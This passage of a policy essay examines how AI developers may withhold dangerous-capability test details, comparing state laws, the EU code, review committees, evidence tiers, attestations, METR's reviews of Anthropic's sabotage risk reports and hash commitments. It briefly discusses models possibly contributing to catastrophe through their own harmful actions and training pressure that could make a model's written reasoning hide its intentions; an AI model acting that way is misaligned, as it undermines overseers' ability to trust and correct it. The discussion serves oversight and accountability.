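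All three laws also forbid developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or their management of it. A developer that invented a danger to hide a poor test would probably violate this ban. The ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it does little about honest mistakes.

In New York and Illinois, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. No one else can sue under either law. If the state had a 10% chance of detecting a false hazard claim, the expected fine for a first violation would be at most $100,000, which is 0.02% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Damage to the company's reputation might cost it much more, but that also depends on someone discovering the false claim.

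Employees are the most likely to know that a hazard claim is false. The California and Illinois laws protect staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers in both states must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. In the earlier model of silent developers, these measures would raise the chance of exposure without requiring the company to show dangerous material to anyone new.

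### Audits in Illinois and Europe

Illinois goes further than the other two states. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, reports and redactions. The auditor must be able to see everything the developer has published under the law in unredacted form. The developer may impose strict security conditions, such as letting the auditor read the material only on the developer's premises or banning notes and copies.

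Because the audit covers the redaction rule, the auditor should in principle ask whether each redaction was necessary. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe the methods used, the kind of information examined and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

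But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for the same contract next year. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a redacted version. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general get only that version, even on request. Illinois therefore gives a private auditor a clearer right to see the withheld material than it gives the state. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required yearly audits starting in 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement.

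The European Union relies more on its regulator. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary document that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted report on each model, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The company can remove material from the summary that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

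The code's transparency chapter covers technical documentation for a wider range of models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies must keep this documentation for at least ten years after a model's release and give it to the AI Office on request. The chapter only recommends publishing it. A developer under the EU code is therefore less able to hide a weak test from the regulator than one in California, but readers may learn no more about the test.

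### Navaie's committee

In the three states, the developer certifies its own redactions, at least until an auditor or a court looks at them. Navaie proposes that a committee approve each decision to withhold something. It would include at least the scientist leading the study, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert on the subject.

The requirements are stricter for more important claims. A company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but it still needs a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. For claims that justify releasing a model or making a policy decision, which would include most below-threshold claims, Navaie wants a permanent body with recorded minutes, modeled on the ethics boards that approve medical research on people.

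The committee has to complete and sign a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm it could do;
- whether redaction, aggregated results or controlled access would reduce the risk;
- how widely the authors will share the material;
- when, or under what conditions, the committee will reconsider.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse permission to withhold the material. For the fourth part, it chooses from four levels: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers also sort information by audience, but Navaie requires a review date or condition for every restriction.

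The authors then add an entry to a public log, listing the type of material withheld, the level of access, the review date and the names of the committee members who signed. Anyone may challenge the restriction on the grounds that it is too broad, the committee was not independent enough, or the review date has passed. A new committee then considers the challenge, and at least half of its members must not have taken part in the original decision.

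For the most consequential claims, the chair also signs a statement that the committee completed the five parts in good faith. The statement covers only the decision to withhold, so outside reviewers would have to assess the quality of the test separately.

Named signatures and a review date would fix two of the main problems with the state laws. The committee would also find it harder to write a vague justification, because it has to describe a particular misuser and route to harm. But the public may see only a brief rationale, and would then have to trust that the full form is better.

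The committee may also not be independent. The safety reviewer must have no connection to the study but could still work for the same company, so a company's committee could consist mostly of its own employees. Navaie does not say how the members should vote, and the voting rule would affect how often the committee makes mistakes. Suppose that publishing a detail would do more good than harm, and that each of three members has a 16% chance of misjudging this, as in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse. If any one member could insist on secrecy, the detail would stay secret about 40% of the time, compared with about 7% under a majority vote. If any one member could instead insist on publication, the committee would release a detail that does more harm than good about 40% of the time, assuming the same chance of misjudgment.

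Self-certification is faster and lowers the chance of a leak, because fewer people need to see dangerous material. A committee of three or four adds a small risk of a leak. That risk is easy to justify for a claim that a model is below a threshold, since a mistaken claim could lead to the release of a dangerous model. It would be harder to justify for every routine experiment, so Navaie's requirements are lighter for early research.

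Navaie also proposes that third parties should check a fixed share of the more consequential safety claims, chosen by lottery. A similar lottery among hazard claims would give reviewers the random sample they need to estimate how many are false. If 20% of all hazard claims were false, even ten random checks would have an 89% chance of finding at least one.

Nobody seems to have tried the committee procedure. Navaie tested only the scoring system for the wider code of research practice, on eight influential papers. Two people independently scored three of these papers and agreed on 83% of 24 judgements, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Navaie does not consider the code "a validated intervention". A company that adopted the code alone would pay for committees and outside checks while its rivals did not, so Navaie suggests that conferences, funders and regulators should require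 it.

### The invented report under these rules

Suppose that the authors of the invented report, which withholds its whole test as hazardous, work for a large frontier developer. If they treated the missing test as a redaction, they might comply with the state laws by replacing the report's second sentence with this one:

> We have removed the test questions, answers and prompts to protect public safety.

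This is an improvement, because the authors no longer claim that everything about the test is dangerous. But they still have not disclosed that the test had only 40 questions, that the model had one attempt at each, or that it had no tools. They could also delete the second sentence altogether and argue that the first is a complete summary of the assessment and its result. Under Navaie's procedure, the log entry might read:

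> Withheld: test questions, answers and prompts. Access: vetted outside testers. Next review: October 2027. Signed by four named committee members.

To also withhold the number of questions or the number of attempts, the committee would have to describe someone who could use that information to do harm. That would be difficult, whether the information was that there were 40 questions or how many attempts were made. The authors would therefore have to publish both numbers or openly break the procedure. Navaie's wider code also requires researchers to publish enough experimental detail to support their claims, so they could not avoid the committee by staying silent, as they can under the state laws.

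| Rules | What the authors would write | What they would keep | Who else could see the withheld test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California and New York | The type of each redaction and the reason for it | The unredacted text, for five years | Nobody automatically |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit report | The same, plus the full audit report until five years after the model's withdrawal | An auditor, if the audit requires it |
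| EU Code of Practice | A public summary, if necessary, and a full report for the regulator | Technical documentation, for at least ten years | The AI Office, as far as the full report covers it |
| Navaie's procedure | A public log entry with a review date and signatures | The committee's signed form | The committee and any vetted testers |

Even people who saw the test might not object to it. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, and neither has to require a test with more than 40 questions. If the framework promised that testers would give models the tools a real attacker would have, the auditor could report that the developer broke that promise. A developer with a vague framework would be harder to fault, so the audit rule gives companies a reason to promise less.

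The ban on misleading statements might also apply, because the report's first sentence suggests more certainty than a 40-question test can provide. A team would struggle to show good faith if it had calculated the uncertainty and published the score without it. If it never did the calculation, it could more easily claim good faith, but it would still have to show that its statement was reasonable.

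### Small developers and inexpert regulators

These rules would require much less if the invented report came from a small company. In California, a developer with revenue below $500 million can be subject to SB 53 if it trains a large enough model, but its report needs only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and does not have to summarise any risk assessment. New York and Illinois make the same distinction. The European Commission likewise describes the safety chapter of its code as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

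The limit spares small companies a burden they might not be able to bear, and for now the largest developers also tend to build the most capable models. But California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the leading ones, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. Navaie's procedure depends on the importance of the claim, not the size of the company, so it would cover a start-up that called its freely downloadable model harmless, although no law requires the start-up to follow it.

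Regulators may also lack the knowledge to challenge a hazard claim. In California, safety reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in Illinois they go to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services. These agencies mainly handle disaster response, security or financial supervision, so they would have to hire or consult people who can tell whether a virology prompt is dangerous. New York will charge large developers for its office's running costs, and that money could pay for such experts.

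Illinois requires its auditors to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced AI models, but it does not require any expertise in biology or chemistry. An auditor could meet the legal standard, read every redacted passage of a weapons test and still have to take the developer's word that those passages are dangerous.

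## What may be claimed when the details stay secret

Even the strictest of these rules leaves some test material secret, and some of it should be. A developer with a good reason to withhold its test questions must still decide what to claim publicly. One option is to claim only what is supported by evidence that someone outside the company can examine.

### Three tiers of evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues use the term right-scaling for weakening a published conclusion until the evidence open to review can support it. They propose that authors submitting to NeurIPS list every safety claim in their paper and assign each one to a tier. The principle fits model reports just as well.

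| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What they may claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Publication would not materially increase risk | Prompts, code, grading rules, the exact model version and instructions for rerunning the test | The full conclusion |
| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but outsiders can review the material in confidence | Private access for a panel or approved auditors; for the public, a summary, a reason for the redactions and the reviewers' statement | A strong conclusion with qualifications |
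| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and the reasons why nobody can review it | Background information only, not that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

Their invented paper on Frontier-7B makes a claim in each tier. Its below-threshold claim, which a panel checked in confidence, belongs to the controlled tier. Another claim is that training raised the model's refusal rate on a public set of prompts from 71% to 94%, and anyone can rerun that test. The paper also reports that 90 days of monitoring suggested no increase in incidents. Outsiders cannot review the monitoring data, so the paper may mention this result but may not use it to justify a release.

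Suppose the developer in the invented report had run the larger test, in which the model got 50 of 400 questions right. If it published the questions, it could claim that the model was below the 20% threshold on that test. If only a panel read them, it could make the same claim, with any caveats from the panel. If nobody outside could read them, it could report the score but not claim that the model was below the threshold. The score would be equally accurate in all three cases, but in the last one readers would have only the developer's word that the test was any good.

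Right-scaling changes the incentive to exaggerate a hazard. In the earlier model of silent developers, a developer benefits from a false hazard claim because readers cannot tell it from a true one. Under right-scaling, a developer that calls its test too dangerous for any reviewer can no longer claim the conclusion it ran the test to support. A developer that chooses the controlled tier can still claim that conclusion, but the panel sees the test and can decide that the material isn't sensitive enough to withhold.

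Vishwarupe and colleagues also want each claim to come with a scope statement that identifies the model version, the test environment, the elicitation and grading methods, and the remaining uncertainty. If the statement is missing, readers should treat the claim as limited in scope, even if every prompt is public.

### Objections to right-scaling

Some tests may be too dangerous to show even to a panel. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a live system for measuring how much a model helps with weapons. A developer with an excellent test of this kind would have to give up a true conclusion. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a company's failure to allow even confidential review "is information about the claim, not a reason to exempt it".

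That reply is incomplete, because secrecy laws could block the review of a sound test. In that case, the developer can still release the model with the safeguards it would need if it were above the threshold, as Anthropic did when it could not rule out that Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1. Such cases should be rare, since even the Frontier Model Forum's most restrictive tier allows national security agencies to see private test sets.

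Companies might also avoid the rules by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review and that regulators give peer-reviewed findings more weight. This may be true of research papers, but companies make most of their below-threshold claims in model reports, which no conference reviews, so a regulator or auditor would have to apply right-scaling there. Readers can also apply it by treating a below-threshold claim that no outsider has reviewed as background information.

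The hardest objection is that few people are qualified to judge these tests, and many of them have ties to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a panel of five to seven people with fixed three-year terms. Academics could serve only if they had received no funding from a leading AI company in the previous two years. Staff of government AI institutes could serve, and so could staff of evaluators such as METR if no single developer supplied most of the evaluator's funding. Members would step aside if they had written a paper with the submitting authors in the previous five years. Company researchers could advise the panel but not vote.

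These rules would remove the obvious conflicts of interest, but the five-year rule could also exclude many of the people who know the tests best. It would not cover someone who hopes to work for the company later, or an evaluator that needs the company's goodwill to test its next model. Vishwarupe and colleagues would spread reviews among several institutions and let the conference assign each paper to one, so that authors could not look for a lenient reviewer.

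The panel would also have little time. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours per paper for the whole panel. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case spent about four person-months, more than ten times as long. In 60 hours, a panel would probably notice that a test had only 40 questions, but it might not read enough transcripts to notice that the automatic grader was rejecting good answers.

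Reviewers can leak material or have it stolen. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Under the proposal, panel members would read the material in a secure environment, keep no copies, and leave a record of what they opened.

### What an attestation has to include

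Confidential review helps the public only if the reviewers report something back. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a model report can omit any detail that the developer reasonably thinks should stay private, without losing credit, on two conditions. The report must confirm that the developer showed that specific detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party must provide an attestation, a signed public statement about what it saw.

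STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test, so a developer could earn credit by showing a bad test to an institute that confirmed receiving it. The standard is higher for elicitation, where the outside party must state that the work was rigorous. Staff of METR and SecureBio, which are natural candidates to write attestations, helped write STREAM. They know the work well but also have an interest in demand for it.

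For an attestation to carry weight, the reviewer should state:

- what it saw, and whether this was the original material or a summary;
- what it asked for and did not get;
- how long it had;
- who paid, and whether the payment depended on the result;
- who could edit or block the statement;
- whether it agrees with the developer's conclusion, or only with the reasons for secrecy.

SecureBio already promises much of this. It sometimes asks companies to cover testing costs and sometimes takes no money, but it never accepts payment that depends on the results, and it discloses any funding. It also publishes how long it had access to the model and whether more access might have changed its judgement.

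Time and access can matter as much as independence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of access, which reviewers could cite in an attestation:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suitable for |
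| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Sending questions and reading answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Some view of the model's internal workings | Substantial | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | Full view of its internal workings, and the ability to train it further | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the test |

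A below-threshold claim often supports a release decision, so it may require AL3 on this scale. An outside team that only queried the model for four days could truthfully report finding nothing dangerous, but the developer should not cite that report as strong evidence that the model lacks the ability in question.

Companies have commercial as well as safety reasons to refuse deeper access. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can work out details of its size and design. Other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and nondisclosure agreements.

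### What METR said about Anthropic's secrets

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in letting outsiders comment on what it withholds. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the April 2026 version of its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also commits it to minimize redactions in its public risk reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the third version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

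According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an outside review but had not done so when the company published its August 2026 risk report. METR's list of publications includes later reviews of two sections of that report.

METR's earlier reviews cover three Anthropic reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published that argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), together with METR's review and an internal one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the same kind of argument for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D”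 section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) considered whether Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research.

| Review | What Anthropic withheld from the public | METR on the secrecy | METR on the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Short passages, mostly on how it trains its models | Justified on balance | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Five passages | Reasonable, though part of one passage could be public | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
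| May 2026 | Internal tests, monitoring results and full survey answers, with no marked redactions | Did not assess it | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |

Anthropic said it made four of the five redactions in the March 2026 report to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought the reason given for that one should also have mentioned operational security. Most of the redactions therefore did not rest on hazard claims, though five is a small sample and a report on weapons tests would probably contain more hazardous material.

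METR wrote that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions. Its main criticisms concerned public evidence, such as Anthropic's reliance on a survey of 16 employees to show the limits of what the model could do. In 2025, however, METR identified hidden material that affected its assessment, including Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing had gone into training Opus 4 than earlier models. METR agreed that the estimate should stay secret but could not directly verify it.

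METR learned more by asking questions than by reading the redacted passages. In 2025 it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model. One concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could make that reasoning a less reliable guide to the model's intentions. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of its report. METR also tried to check the company's answers by interviewing employees, but had spoken to only one by the time it published.

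The survey shows how a summary of secret evidence can mislead even when nothing is redacted. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given answers other than "unlikely", and Anthropic followed up with them. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR told Anthropic and expected the company to correct the report.

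The lowest answer on the survey was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen employees who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 1%. In a summary of the review, METR (2026) writes that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research after months of use. The statement "METR agrees with our conclusion" would have been true, but alone it would have hidden METR's criticism of the evidence.

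Anthropic could remove sensitive information from both 2026 reviews and could veto their publication. It did not use the veto, and the only change came in March, when METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about Anthropic's training methods. METR was free to disclose that a review was taking place, so a veto would have been noticeable. Even so, METR wants the company to be able only to redact reviews in future, not veto them. If companies could quietly veto critical reviews, the published ones would look more favourable than reviewers' real opinions. For example, if 40 of 100 reviews were critical and companies blocked 30 of those, only 10 of the 70 published reviews would be critical.

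METR has also published much shorter statements about redactions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, states in one sentence that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the report. METR's Lucas Sato gave more detail about the cuts from a METR report on an OpenAI model, listing items such as long extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist. He added that no cut had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Such a list reveals nothing dangerous and lets readers judge whether the missing items could matter.

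### Proving later what a secret document contained

Readers of an attestation have to trust the reviewer. With a hash commitment, a developer can prove later what a document contained without showing it to anyone now. A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, such as the 64 characters produced by the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files with the same string.

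A developer could use a hash to show that it set its threshold before it saw the score:

1. It writes down the threshold and the reasons for it, and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the hash of this document and publishes the hash with a date, somewhere it cannot quietly edit.
3. It runs the test.
4. Once the document is no longer dangerous, it publishes the document, including the random number.
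5. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches.

The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the document's contents. Without it, if the document contained only the words "threshold: 20%", an outsider could hash the same phrase with every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which hash matched. A 128-bit random number has about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, far too many to try.

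A dishonest developer could publish hashes of several documents, each committing to a different threshold, and later reveal only the convenient one. If the documents said 10%, 20% and 30%, it could wait for a score of 12.5% and then reveal the one that said 20%. To prevent this, developers should label each hash with its subject, keep a public list of the hashes and set a date for revealing each document. Readers could then assume the worst about any document that was never revealed.

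The method suits software flaws because the danger largely passes once people have installed the fix. Anthropic published hashes of documents about such flaws when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It is unclear whether it has since revealed any of the documents. Without them, the hashes cannot show that the flaws were serious, or even that they existed.

A hash can prove that a document existed by a certain date and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the test was good, because 40 bad questions produce as valid a hash as 400 good ones. Some weapons questions may also never become safe to publish.

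Even so, hashes could make confidential review more reliable. A reviewer could check the questions it was shown against a hash made before the test, so the developer could not show it a better test than the one it ran. A regulator could also use a hash to check that the unredacted text a company has kept under state law is the original. Instead of using a hash, a developer could register its threshold with an outside body before the test, as in STREAM's sample answer. That body could also object if the threshold made no sense.

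### The invented report, rewritten

The developer behind the invented report can now publish much more without revealing a dangerous detail. In this version, the experts' score, the reviewer and the hash are also invented.

> The model answered 5 of 40 virology questions correctly (12.5%, with a 95% interval of 5.5% to 26%). It had one attempt at each question and no tools, and it refused none. Virologists averaged 40% on the same questions. Before the test, we published a threshold of 20%, half the virologists' score. Because the interval includes 20%, we do not claim that the model is below the threshold. We have added stronger safeguards and will run a larger test with tools. We withhold the questions, answers and prompts because they describe work with dangerous viruses, and we will reconsider this decision in October 2027. An outside reviewer has read them, and its statement follows.

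The reviewer's signed statement might read:

> We read all 40 questions, the answer key, the prompts and the model's answers. The questions and answer key match the hash that the developer published before the test. We asked to test the model ourselves, but the developer refused. We had ten working days, and the developer paid us a fixed fee. It could ask us to remove hazardous details but could not block this statement, and it requested no changes. We agree that the questions, answers and prompts should stay secret. The automatic grader rejected one answer that we consider correct, so the score should be 6 of 40. We also agree that the test cannot show that the model is below the threshold.

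With the reviewer's correction, the score rises to 15%, and the 95% interval becomes about 7% to 29%. Readers can check this calculation and question the choice of threshold. They also know that nobody outside the company has tested the model. The developer could not easily explain this as a precaution against leaking the questions, since the reviewer had already read them.

Neither text would help anyone make a weapon. An attacker might learn that the model could be more capable than its score suggests, but the developer has already added safeguards for that possibility. With the rewrite, the developer gives up its reassuring conclusion and has to pay for a larger test. Readers still can't judge whether the 40 questions were good and have to rely on the reviewer for that.
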